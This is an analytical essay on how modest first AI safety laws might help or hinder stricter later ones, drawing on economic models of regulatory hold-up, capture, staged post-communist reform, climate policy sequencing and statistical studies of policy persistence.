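Firms may also refuse to invest in cheaper ways to comply, and many rules are unaffordable without that investment. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, study this situation with a government and a group of polluting firms. The government proposes a rule, the firms decide whether to make an irreversible investment that lowers the cost of compliance, and the government then decides whether to go ahead. The firms may hold back so that the government has to abandon the rule, which is an example of what economists call *hold-up*.

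An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can gain by not investing. Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth 6. A firm that invests 3 can then comply for 2, while a firm that doesn't invest would have to spend 8 to comply. Investing and complying costs 5 in total, which is less than the harm prevented, so the rule is worthwhile. But a regulator who compares the harm with the remaining cost of compliance will impose the rule only if the firm has invested. The firm therefore pays 5 if it invests and nothing if it doesn't, so it doesn't invest.

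The firm's refusal to invest works because the regulator cannot commit to the rule in advance. If the firm were certain the rule would take effect whether or not it invested, it would compare 5 with 8 and invest.

Gersbach and Glazer find that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem when it is the government's only tool. Tradable permits can. Under a permit system, the government limits total emissions and firms buy and sell the right to emit. There is then an outcome in which every firm invests and the government still wants to impose the limit when the time comes. One way to see why is to imagine a single firm that holds out after the others have invested. It can buy permits from firms that are now able to cut emissions cheaply, so the limit remains affordable for the industry as a whole and the regulator has no reason to drop it. The firm that held out has to pay for permits, so it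 would have done better to invest. Since every firm anticipates this, there may be no trading at all, and Gersbach and Glazer observe that a lack of trade may even be a sign that firms have cut pollution a lot. (They show that such an outcome exists, which leaves open whether the firms might settle on a different one.)

AI developers could use the same tactic. A legislature that wants compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities may hear that reliable tests don't exist, and developers who don't want to be tested have little reason to invent them. The permit remedy would be hard to apply to AI, however. One factory's extra cuts can offset another's emissions, but one developer's care doesn't undo the harm if a rival's model helps someone build a biological weapon.

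The principle that a firm should lose by holding out when others invest might also apply to AI. If only developers that pass the tests may release new models, and at least one developer is ready, a regulator can enforce the rule without shutting down the industry, and the others lose customers until they catch up. This fails if all the developers hold out together, which is easier for five firms than for fifty. The state can also pay for some of the investment. For example, California's register of AI auditors could make it harder for developers to argue later that nobody is qualified to audit them.

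### A race against a growing industry

Callander's chapter describes the political danger of waiting to regulate. It makes the argument in prose, without a formal model, but draws on formal work by Callander and others. The participants are a policymaker who wants to serve the public, an industry that grows around a new technology, and voters. At first nobody knows which rules the technology needs. People find out mainly by using it, so the policymaker learns as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry money, employees and supporters, which it can use to block the rules she eventually decides on.

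The argument assumes that the industry's growth both reveals its harms and gives it political power. If researchers could discover the harms in a laboratory, the policymaker could wait for their results before letting the industry expand.

In a simple formalisation, which isn't Callander's, *K* is the size the industry must reach before the policymaker knows enough to regulate it well, and *P* is the size at which it can block her. She learns enough in time if *K* is smaller than *P*. How fast the industry grows doesn't matter, because slower growth delays her learning and the industry's power equally. Slowing AI development helps her only if she can also learn in ways that don't depend on the industry's size, such as through government research. Otherwise she has to lower *K* or raise *P*.

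Both of Callander's remedies aim mainly to raise *P*. One is to separate market power from politics by giving authority over AI to an independent agency. Legislators can still overrule an agency, but the filibuster makes that difficult in the US Senate, so the obstacles that protect the status quo would protect the agency's power to write new rules. The danger is *regulatory capture*, in which the industry steers regulation to benefit itself against the public interest. Callander thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would be less vulnerable to capture, and asks how different finance might look if the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the misconduct of the 2000s instead of after it. More modestly, the legislature could clearly assign AI to one existing agency, so that firms can't seek out the friendliest one. Legislators would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists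 or engineers should run the agency.

The other remedy is to shape the industry so that its market power is harder to use in politics. Callander suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with many jobs and a sympathetic message. Regulators could influence this by choosing whether to regulate AI models or the applications built on them. If the industry divides politically, its firms may also compete for policymakers' attention and reveal what they know about the technology.

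Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, give a reason to doubt this last benefit. They solve a model in which a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. One firm already leads the existing market, and the other firms are entrants that earn nothing unless she approves the technology. The firms know how good all the products would be, but the regulator doesn't. Before she decides, each firm recommends the policy that suits it best, or stays silent if it has nothing to gain.

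An entrant that would win the new market always recommends approval, even if the technology is harmful, so the regulator learns little from its recommendation. The incumbent's endorsement is more informative because the incumbent would be giving up profits it already earns. But it endorses the technology only if it expects to win the new market. In the model, every firm has the same chance of having the best product, so the incumbent wins half the time when there are two firms and one time in ten when there are ten. As competition grows, the regulator has less information she can rely on, and if she mainly wants to avoid harm, the chance that she approves anything falls towards zero.

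The effect on AI regulation may be the opposite, because the model starts from a ban, while most places allow developers to release AI models unless a law stops them. Where release is the default, a regulator who learns nothing may leave weak rules in place. Callander and Li also assume that firms can make claims but cannot supply evidence. This assumption suggests one way a modest law could help. A duty to report incidents or disclose test results would give officials evidence they can check, which would lower the *K* described above.

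Callander also worries that the earliest firms will lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach over their competitors'. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach even if another would be better. A first AI law could contribute to this if large developers helped write its testing standards around the models they already sell. They would then have a reason to oppose replacing those standards, including with stricter ones that suited a different kind of model.

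His main evidence that money can become influence quickly is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. This example shows how fast a rich industry can enter politics, but it doesn't show that industries usually gain influence before policymakers can regulate them.

### When a weak minimum lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* is about investment, and its model shows how a rule can change what firms build. It does not cover the politics of later laws, but what firms have built can change how they respond to the next rule.

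One firm, the developer, makes a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms, and the firms then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer brings the technology to safety level *x* at a cost of *x²*, and the specialist raises it to *y* at a further cost of *(y − x)²*. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level *y*, so customers pay for safety.

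If the two firms split revenue equally and face no regulation, the developer chooses 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so the technology reaches 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 in revenue at a cost of 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver at least 0.49, which is less than the firms were already delivering. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it receives nothing to build on, so the developer spends nothing on safety and collects half of the revenue, earning 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work, makes almost no profit, and stops at exactly 0.49.

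With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety falls by about a quarter at worst. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved in costs. At 0.5 or above, safety can't fall below its unregulated level as long as the firms stay in business. The harmful range is narrower when the developer gets a smaller share of the revenue. If it gets a fifth, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. More generally, some weak minimum backfires in the model whenever each firm gets part of the revenue and the rule applies only to the specialist.

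By contrast, if stronger minimums require the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this through a promise alone. If the developer invested 0.5 and trusted the specialist to raise safety to 1, the specialist would stop at 0.75, because that would earn it 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it wouldn't invest 0.5. A law requiring these minimums makes the promise credible, and both firms would be willing to pay for it. This is one possible reason for AI companies to call for regulation, although a company may also do so to head off something stricter.

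A strong rule on the specialist alone would also raise safety, but most of the gain would go to the developer. If only the specialist had to reach 1, the developer could invest about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist in business with no profit. The specialist would therefore have good reason to lobby against this rule but reason to support the two-sided one.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a similar supply chain, in which one provider of a language model serves several competing firms, and does not find the backfiring effect. The provider invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety work and decide how much to produce. Minimum standards never reduce total safety investment in this model, though strict ones cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

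The two models differ in how specialists respond when the developer does less on safety. In the backfiring model, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so a cut by the developer reduces the final product's safety by the same amount. In Tsoy's model, each firm has a target and makes up any shortfall, so a legal minimum below the target changes nothing. Hospitals and banks that face lawsuits when their AI fails may behave like Tsoy's firms, but a small company that lacks the skills to test a model probably can't make up a shortfall.

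Neither model fits catastrophic risk well. Tsoy excludes it and considers errors such as toxic output or bad advice. The backfiring model assumes that safety brings in revenue, but customers may pay little extra for an AI that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. SB 53 regulates the developers of the largest AI models, so it isn't the kind of rule that backfires in the backfiring model. California's companion chatbot law, which puts duties on operators, is closer to that kind of rule when the operator has built its product on another company's AI model.

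### How investment changes the cost of the next rule

The effect of sunk investment can go in either direction. Suppose a developer may one day face a strict rule, such as compulsory outside testing before every release. Before building its products, it could design them to comply at a cost of 1, so it would spend at most 1 on lobbying against the rule. Once its products, contracts and schedules depend on releasing models quickly, adapting would cost 3, so it would spend up to 3. If persuading a key legislator to block the rule costs 2, the rule passes if it is proposed before the developer builds and fails if it is proposed afterwards.

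A different first investment has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer has nobody who can test its models, so complying with the next rule would cost it 4, while blocking the rule would cost 3. The developer would block it. But if a modest first law has already made the developer build a testing team, complying would cost only 2 more, so it wouldn't block the rule. It may even welcome the rule if a rival with no testing team would have to spend 4.

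The numbers are the most the developer would spend, and actual lobbying may cost much less. In the first case the developer needs to pay only 2 to stop the rule, and it may not need to pay anything if legislators already agree with it. Low spending on lobbying is therefore poor evidence that a developer has little at stake.

A modest law adds to later opposition only if it leads developers to invest more in products that a strict rule would disrupt, for example by assuring them that no stricter rule is coming. Developers may build products that depend on fast releases even without a modest law. In that case, adapting costs 3 by the time a strict bill arrives, whether or not the modest law passed, and the damage comes from the delay that Callander describes. Advocates who turn down a modest law and wait would then face the same opposition later and would have no testing team.

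The example also leaves out foresight. A developer that thinks having a testing team makes a stricter rule more likely has a reason to keep the team small, much as Gersbach and Glazer's firms refuse to invest, but one that is sure the rule will come anyway would rather prepare early and pay less. Firms' expectations about a stricter rule therefore affect how hard it will be for lawmakers to pass. If a weak minimum led a developer to cut its safety staff, as in the backfiring model, the next rule would cost it more than if the first had never passed.

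The first rule's effect on later lobbying therefore depends on which investment it induces. A duty to publish a safety plan may require only a few lawyers and writers, and an investment that small will hardly change what a developer would spend to stop an audit requirement. A duty to monitor models for serious incidents should reduce that spending more, because the developer could use the same staff and software to comply with a stricter rule. A duty to run specified tests and keep the results would probably reduce it most, as long as the stricter rule used similar tests. But a federal law that required plans and barred the states from going further would encourage developers to invest in complying with lenient rules and give them little reason to prepare for strict ones.

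## Models and data on reform in stages

Models with one or two lobbying firms leave out most of the people who gain or lose when a law changes. Economists studied these wider groups after 1989, when the countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union began to replace planned economies, in which the state owned most firms and set prices, with markets. Each government had to reform prices, ownership, trade, banking and company law. It could do this all at once (a "big bang") or start with some reforms and leave the rest for later. The economists' research on whether early reforms helped or hindered later ones is relevant to modest AI laws, although the comparison does not hold in every respect.

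### Why people vote against a reform that would help most of them

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed how uncertainty can turn a majority against a reform that would benefit a majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform would raise the incomes of 60 workers out of 100 by 5 each and lower the incomes of the other 40 by 3 each. Forty of the winners already know they will gain. The remaining 60 workers know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about 0.33, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though it would raise the workers' total income by 180.

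If a government adopted the reform anyway, the 20 unsuspecting winners would find out that they had gained, and a vote to repeal it would fail by 60 to 40, so such a reform is harder to start than to keep. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) later modeled staged reform using the same kind of uncertainty.

### Starting with a step that is cheap to undo

Starting with only part of a reform can overcome this reluctance. Dewatripont and Roland (1995) compared big-bang and gradual strategies in *The design of reform packages under uncertainty* and found that gradual ones may be easier to start.

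The cost of reversal helps to explain why. Suppose a full reform is equally likely to work or fail, and is worth 10 to a typical voter if it works and −15 if it fails. Undoing a failed reform costs 12, so voters would rather undo it than lose 15. On average they expect to lose 1, so they reject the reform. Suppose instead that the government can begin with a small step that costs 1, reveals whether the full reform would work, and costs 3 to undo. If the reform would work, voters continue and end up with 9. If it would fail, they undo the step and end up with −4. On average they gain 2.5, so they agree to start.

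The small step has to be informative, because otherwise voters would face the same losing gamble at the second stage and refuse to continue.

A step that is easy to undo is also vulnerable to a change of government. Dewatripont and Roland (1993), in the working-paper version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, found that gradual reform may nevertheless become harder to reverse. After a sudden reform, firms may keep their options open by delaying investment until they see whether the reform lasts, so few of them lose much if the government undoes it. If a gradual reform makes firms more willing to invest, it becomes harder to undo because reversal would waste what they have spent.

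Dewatripont and Roland also found that the best order of steps creates supporters for later steps. For example, a government might let people open private shops before it stops subsidising state-owned ones. The new shopkeepers will then support ending the subsidies, because the money goes to their competitors. If the government ended the subsidies first, it would face opposition from people who had lost their jobs, and it would not yet have the shopkeepers' support.

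Gradual reform can also be the best option when money is limited. *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition to a Market Economy* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991) models a government that wants to pay workers to leave overstaffed firms but doesn't know who has good prospects elsewhere. To get all the departures it wants at once, it may have to offer everyone enough to persuade the most reluctant. A smaller offer costs much less but attracts only those who are ready to go. The government can't commit to stopping there, so it later makes another proposal.

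Dewatripont and Roland (1992) showed in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints* that, in the same setting, a government that controls the agenda can sometimes win a majority for a plan that leaves the majority worse off over time. A group that expects to be in the minority later may accept concessions now, and the government can use that group's votes to take more from another group. They concluded that people should not overestimate democracy as an obstacle to useful reform.

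### Early winners who stop the next step

The strategy of creating supporters depends on people who gain from one step wanting the next. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that in many post-communist countries the people who gained from early reforms did the most to prevent further ones.

Most earlier accounts focused on the people who lose from reform. Economists described reform as a J-curve, in which living standards fall before they rise. They expected unemployed workers and pensioners to suffer first and vote the reformers out, so they thought a government needed protection from voters until the benefits arrived. Faster reform would mean a deeper fall and a greater risk of reversal.

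Hellman used World Bank scores to sort the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. The table shows the average for each group. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality.

| Extent of reform | GDP in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
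| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

Output fell least in the countries that reformed most and furthest in those that stopped partway. In six of the eleven countries in the two groups that reformed most, voters replaced reform governments with more moderate ones, but the reforms survived. Between 1989 and 1994, Bulgaria and Slovakia were the only post-communist countries where any liberalisation score fell, and each drop was only from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means fully liberalised.

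Hellman argued that partial reform creates profits that full reform would remove. Where a government freed foreign trade but kept domestic prices low, managers of state firms could buy oil at the subsidised price and sell it abroad at the world price. Freeing domestic prices would have ended that profit. Bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed measures to stabilise the economy, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. These groups wanted reform to stop where it was, rather than a return to the old system. Hellman called the result a *partial reform equilibrium*.

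In his model, the early winners support each step until their profits peak and then try to block the rest. They are few and each has a lot at stake, so Olson would expect them to organise easily. Inequality rose most in the partly reformed countries, which fits this account, and it doubled in Russia.

Hellman also expected reform to go further where the losers had more political influence, because they could limit what the winners blocked. Political rights and the extent of reform did rise together, with a correlation of 0.78 (the maximum is 1). Reform also tended to go further under larger governing coalitions, with a correlation of 0.72, although the simplest veto-player models predict less change under broader coalitions. Hellman argues that the winners find it harder to capture a broad coalition than a single ruling party.

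These are averages and correlations for a small set of countries, and Hellman acknowledged that much of this evidence can't establish causation. Countries with closer ties to western Europe, for instance, may have found both democracy and market reform easier. He also had no direct measure of the winners' power, so his evidence that they blocked reform comes mainly from examples.

### Testing the two accounts against each other

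*The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev 2005) compared the J-curve account with Hellman's, using data on 25 countries from 1989 to 1999. If losers are the main obstacle, as in the J-curve account, governments that answer to voters should reform less, and high unemployment should make reversal more likely. If winners are the main obstacle, as in Hellman's account, these governments should reform more. Slantchev judged progress by inflation and by income per person compared with 1987.

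With other conditions equal, his model predicted inflation of about 55% in a democracy and more than 110% in an authoritarian state. It predicted income would fall by less than 24% in the democracy and by about 32% in the authoritarian state. Higher unemployment went with lower inflation and better growth, contrary to the J-curve account.

One result favoured the J-curve account over Hellman's argument, which suggests that secure leaders serve entrenched winners. Countries whose leaders stayed in office longer tended to do better, but the effect was weak in democracies, where the J-curve account predicts it should be strongest. In simulations with 20% unemployment, authoritarian states also controlled inflation slightly better than democracies.

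Slantchev considered the evidence overwhelmingly in Hellman's favour. But it is stronger evidence against the J-curve account than for Hellman's, because Slantchev left out the winners' influence, thinking it nearly impossible to measure. Democracies could have done better for some other reason, and inflation and income depend on much more than whether a government continued its reforms. If unemployment was high because a government had closed failing factories, the link between unemployment and better results may be weak evidence of how voters react to losing their jobs.

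### How early success can reduce support

People who lose from a reform may still block it. Jain and colleagues describe a case in which they do so because the first stage went fairly well.

In their model, a reform moves workers from a declining sector to a growing one in two stages. After each stage, the majority elects a government that can tax the better-paid workers to compensate the others. In an invented example, everyone earns 100 at first. After the first stage, workers who have moved earn 120 and those left behind earn 90. If the second stage goes ahead, workers in the growing sector earn 130, three in ten of those left behind join them, and the rest earn 80. A government elected by the workers left behind makes everyone's income equal, while one elected by the workers who moved pays no compensation.

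| Share who move in the first stage | Majority after the first stage | Its final income if reform stops | Its expected final income if reform continues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Workers left behind | 96 | 102 | Reform continues |
| 40% | Workers left behind | 102 | 95 | Reform stops |
| 60% | Workers who moved | 120 | 130 | Reform continues |

If 20% of workers move in the first stage, the second brings the total to 44%. The workers left behind keep their majority, so they will share in the gains and vote to continue. If 40% move in the first stage, the second would bring the total to 58%. The workers left behind would lose their majority and their compensation, so they stop the reform, although continuing would have raised average income from 102 to 109.

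A state that is better at redistribution can make this problem worse. If taxes could close only three-tenths of the gap between each worker's wage and the average, stopping would give the workers left behind about 94, so they would prefer the gamble worth 95. The effect reverses when few of them can hope to move in the second stage, because they will then agree to that stage only if the state can compensate them.

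Jain and colleagues offer the model to explain surveys in which support for reform fell as the economy improved. In Peru under President Alberto Fujimori, for example, Stokes estimated that a rise in GDP from its lowest to its highest level during the reform would have increased opposition by 30%. Stokes thought voters might have believed that things had to get worse before they got better, and so taken an early recovery as a sign that the reform was failing. Either explanation could account for that pattern.

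### Policy sequencing in Germany and California

Research on climate policy gives a more hopeful account of first steps, and climate policy is closer to safety regulation because it also adds duties. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) named four barriers to strict climate policy and described how an early measure might lower each. Their 2018 article kept the same four barriers, as a co-author explained in *What stands in the way becomes the way* on Legal Planet.

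Early support for a new technology can make later targets cheaper to meet. In 2000, German solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. Germany guaranteed producers a fixed price for renewable electricity, which created a market where manufacturers could learn to make panels more cheaply. Germany and California had both aimed to get 20% of their electricity from renewables by 2020. As costs fell, Germany raised its target to 30% and California raised its target to 33%. California later added a target of 50% by 2030.

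The German policy nearly became too expensive to sustain. The surcharge that paid for it rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, which provoked public criticism. The government then moved towards setting support levels by auction, a reform that Pahle and colleagues think was probably essential for further expansion.

An early measure can create groups that profit from the policy, and exemptions can placate groups that would otherwise fight it. Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable electricity benefited new manufacturers and investors outside the large utilities, who became a political force in favour of the policy. The government also fully or partly exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from the surcharge that funded those prices. In California, green businesses helped defend the state's climate law against a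 2010 ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed it.

*Institutions.* Officials can gain expertise from an early policy and use it to run a stricter one. California's Air Resources Board had regulated air pollution for decades before it took on climate change, so it had technical staff and a working relationship with the legislature. In Germany, the economics ministry had mainly promoted the interests of established industry, which gave opponents of renewables an informal veto. The environment minister bypassed this veto in 2002 by taking over responsibility for renewable energy.

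Jurisdictions can free ride on each other's emissions cuts, because a state that cuts emissions pays the cost while the whole world benefits. Some of its industry may also move elsewhere. One remedy is to get other places to adopt similar rules. The US Clean Air Act lets California request permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government's, and other states may then copy them. This has happened repeatedly, and federal standards have tightened as a result.

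Pahle and colleagues chose Germany and California because they were among the most advanced jurisdictions in climate policy, so these two cases can't show how often sequencing works. That would require data from many countries. The causes are also hard to separate. By the time the paper was written, global markets were driving most of the fall in solar prices, so a state could have found higher targets affordable without any early policy of its own. Pahle and colleagues present their conclusions as hypotheses and say that an argument for sequencing must show that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy lowered it, and that this led to a stricter policy.

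They also found a possible example of Hellman's problem in Germany, where anecdotal evidence suggests that the renewables industry has opposed stricter carbon pricing that would replace its support payments. The firms that helped tighten one kind of policy may therefore be obstructing another.

### Who gains from a first AI safety law

German solar manufacturers and the Russian managers who sold cheap domestic oil abroad all gained from the first stage of a reform. The manufacturers could gain more from higher renewables targets, but the managers would lose their profits if domestic oil prices rose to world levels. A first AI safety law may likewise benefit some groups that would gain from further regulation and others that would lose from it.

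| Group | Possible gain from a modest law | Likely effect of a stricter law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Some voluntary business | Gain if audits become compulsory, lose if the state does them itself |
| Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities | More demand for tests to support safety plans | Gain if outside testing becomes compulsory, lose if new standards exclude their methods |
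| Large developers that already comply | A better reputation at little extra cost | Lose from new duties, unless rivals lose more |
| Small developers below the law's threshold | An advantage over competitors that the law covers | Lose if coverage widens |
| Developers that the law shields from lawsuits or state rules | Lower legal costs and lighter duties | Lose if the stricter law removes the shield |

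Auditors and evaluators are the closest equivalent to the solar manufacturers, but they may be weaker allies. A voluntary scheme brings them little revenue, and much of that would come from the developers they check. An auditor with three large clients may hesitate to lobby for a rule that all three oppose.

Large developers have more money and influence, so it matters most whether the first law gives them a new reason to resist the second. Spending on compliance with a modest law can weaken that resistance, as in the earlier example of the testing team. But a modest law can also strengthen resistance if developers benefit from it. If a strict law would leave a developer 10 units worse off than no law would, and a modest law would leave it 3 units better off, then replacing the modest law with the strict one would leave it 13 units worse off. The developer would therefore have more reason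 to oppose the strict law than if there had been no law before it.

Hellman's early winners had something to protect because market reform gave them new profits. SB 53 gives developers little to protect beyond their reputations and any advantage over less careful rivals. As in Coate and Morris's model, a first law is more likely to entrench developers if it also shields them from lawsuits or state rules. Hellman's argument also applies to exemptions, because a small developer that has built its business below the threshold may fight to keep it there.

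### Adding duties instead of removing privileges

Dewatripont and Roland's case for a small first step depends on what people learn from it, whether the reform removes privileges or adds duties. Incident reports could show whether stricter rules are worth their cost. A duty to publish a safety plan is as easy to undo as a duty to report incidents but reveals less, because a well-written plan doesn't show whether the developer follows it or whether an audit would find problems.

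The uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik describe also applies to AI developers. A company that doesn't know whether its models would pass a compulsory test may oppose the test, even if its models would pass and its competitors' would fail. Voluntary tests under a modest law would show some companies that they have little reason to oppose a compulsory test, and others that they have good reason to oppose it.

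The public is less likely to notice the gains from AI safety laws than those from market reforms, because workers who move to better jobs can see their pay rise, but nobody can point to the AI disaster that a safety law prevented. AI safety laws therefore have no close equivalent to the voters who would defend a successful market reform, and the rarity of reversals in Hellman's data is weak evidence that these laws would last. The firms that bear the costs of the laws also have reason to seek their reversal, whereas the most powerful groups in Hellman's account wanted to keep the reforms they already had.

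The model of Jain and colleagues applies less directly to AI safety laws, which don't usually tax winners to compensate losers. But its reasoning could apply to a bargain in which developers accept audits in return for protection from lawsuits. Developers may refuse it, even if it would benefit both sides, because they expect the audits to strengthen their opponents, who would then persuade legislators to withdraw the protection.

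Lack of expertise seems the easiest of the four sequencing barriers for a first AI law to lower, since officials would learn by enforcing it. The law is less certain to lower costs. Manufacturers learned to make solar panels cheaply by making many of them, but evaluators may have to devise new tests each time models gain new abilities. Experience could make each test cheaper while the number of tests a model needs keeps rising.

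Free riding could even lead to weaker rules. Pahle and colleagues suggest that states can adopt different rules, which makes trade across state lines harder and may prompt the federal government to act. AI developers that dislike these differences have a reason to ask for a national law, but they may ask for a weak one that overrides the states. California was able to raise national vehicle standards repeatedly because the Clean Air Act preserved its ability to set stricter standards of its own. A federal AI law that displaced state rules without a similar exception would prevent states from raising national AI standards in this way.

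## Statistical studies of persistence, tightening and lobbying

The models differ on whether a first law makes a second more or less likely, and only statistics on real laws can show which effect tends to be larger. Most researchers have studied how long laws last, because checking whether a law still exists is much easier than measuring how strict it has become.

### How long enacted policies last

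Public opinion can explain both why a state passes a policy and why the policy is still there fifty years later, which makes it hard to tell whether passing the policy is what made it last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying only close referendums. His data trace more than 800 policies that American states have put to such votes since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on an economics blog.

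Each result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. A measure that wins 50.5% is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5%, and rain in one county might have reversed the two results. The measures that barely passed are therefore similar on average to those that barely failed, except that they became law. If the two groups differ greatly decades later, passage is the likely cause. Statisticians call this method a *regression discontinuity* design.

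Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. About half of the passed policies in force after a century would therefore probably have been in force anyway, so looking only at successful measures overstates the effect of the original vote. Most of the defeated measures that eventually passed did so within the first few decades, and the gap between the groups then narrowed very slowly.

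Most of the narrowly defeated policies were not in force a century later, so an advocate who lets a modest bill fail while holding out for a stricter one can't assume that the modest one will soon return. But the figures cover only the return of the same policy or something close to it, so they don't show how often a defeat helped a stricter one pass.

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, and neither side bothers to reopen it. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support over time. This is evidence against the optimists' expectation that a first law creates its own defenders, although many of the measures in his data had no equivalent of the auditors who might profit from an AI law. He also found that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote were somewhat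 less persistent. If AI continues to matter to voters as much as the 2026 exit poll suggests, a first AI law may be easier to tighten or loosen than the average ballot measure.

All of this evidence is about whether policies survive. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy, or a version of it, was in place, so a law could count as surviving even if legislators later toughened or weakened it, or if it drifted.

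He looked for signs that a policy led to a stronger version of itself or provoked a backlash. For example, a ban on battery cages for hens might lead to a ban on the roomier "enriched" cages. He found suggestive signs of small reactions of this kind. He didn't test whether a cage ban made other animal welfare laws more likely. That test would be closer to the question of whether a duty to publish an AI safety plan leads to compulsory audits.

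Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, except that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. He found a similar result for taxes. A single vote seems to matter less when legislators can adjust the policy by degrees. This matters for AI because safety rules can be adjusted in this way. For example, a law can require audits yearly or only occasionally, and can cover three companies or thirty.

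### Whether modest policies lead to strict ones

Climate policy offers the broadest data on the order in which governments adopt modest and strict measures. Pahle and colleagues based their account of policy sequencing, in which modest measures come before strict ones, on Germany and California. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) looked for the same pattern in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They treated a carbon price, which emitters pay through a tax or a permit system, as the strict policy at the end of the sequence.

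In the working-paper version, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), Linsenmeier and his co-authors sorted national climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations, research funding and carbon pricing. For each of the 28 possible pairs, they checked which type countries tended to adopt first, then combined the results into a full order. Carbon pricing came last or nearly last.

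They also gave each country a score from 0 to 48, with one point for each policy type it had adopted in each of six sectors. They paired each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not yet adopted one, and repeated the pairing 1,000 times. The adopters had significantly higher scores. Among the adopters, countries with higher scores tended to set higher carbon prices. On average, countries took between 5 and 18 years to get from other policies to a carbon price.

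These results fit policy sequencing, but they could also appear if early policies had no effect on later ones. Suppose that concern about the climate grows at different speeds in different countries, and that every government starts subsidies at one level of concern and adopts a carbon price at a higher level. Every country would then introduce subsidies before a carbon price. The countries adopting a carbon price in any year would have more policies than the rest because their voters would be more concerned, and they might well set higher prices for the same reason. Linsenmeier and colleagues adjusted for income, education, corruption, political globalisation and fossil fuels, but none of these directly measures voters' concern about the climate.

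Causation may also run the other way, because a government that has already decided on a carbon price may first subsidise clean energy to soften the price's impact. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they can't tell from their data whether this happened or whether subsidies made an unplanned carbon price possible. If carbon prices followed subsidies only because governments had already planned them, the pattern gives no reason to expect that a duty to publish AI safety plans will lead to required audits where the legislature has no plan to require them.

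Countries may also adopt carbon pricing by imitating others. *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (2022), by the same three economists, found robust evidence that carbon pricing spreads from one country to another. If a country copies its neighbour's carbon price, its own earlier policies may have had little influence on the decision. Imitation could help explain why recent adopters seem to have had fewer policies in place when they introduced carbon prices, but so could cheaper ways to cut emissions and growing public support.

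The order of policies comes from countries that eventually adopted a carbon price, so it can't show how many countries adopted modest policies and then stopped. This gap in the sample matters more for the question of stalling. By the end of 2020, about 40 countries had a national carbon price and about 150 did not. The United States, for example, has had subsidies and regulations for decades without a national carbon price. Countries could also adopt a carbon price without many earlier steps. The sample omits Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark, all early adopters of carbon pricing, because the records of their other policies are incomplete.

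*Which drives what?*, a newer study by Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, aims to get closer to causes. It proposes to apply a method called Granger causality to climate targets, carbon prices and emissions in a large group of countries over about 20 years. The method tests whether past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Targets would pass the test if countries that tightened them tended to raise carbon prices a few years later, even allowing for the earlier path of prices. The conference abstract gives no results. The method would also be unreliable where governments plan ahead, because a subsidy introduced to prepare for a carbon price would help to predict the price without having caused its adoption.

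*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) gives a cleaner test in a narrower field, American land preservation. It compares municipalities where a referendum on preserving land barely passed with those where one barely failed. The places where it failed later held about 0.5 more referendums and passed about 0.28 more, so a narrow win didn't lead to more later wins than a narrow loss did. Counting the original vote, the places that won were still ahead by about 0.72 passed referendums on average.

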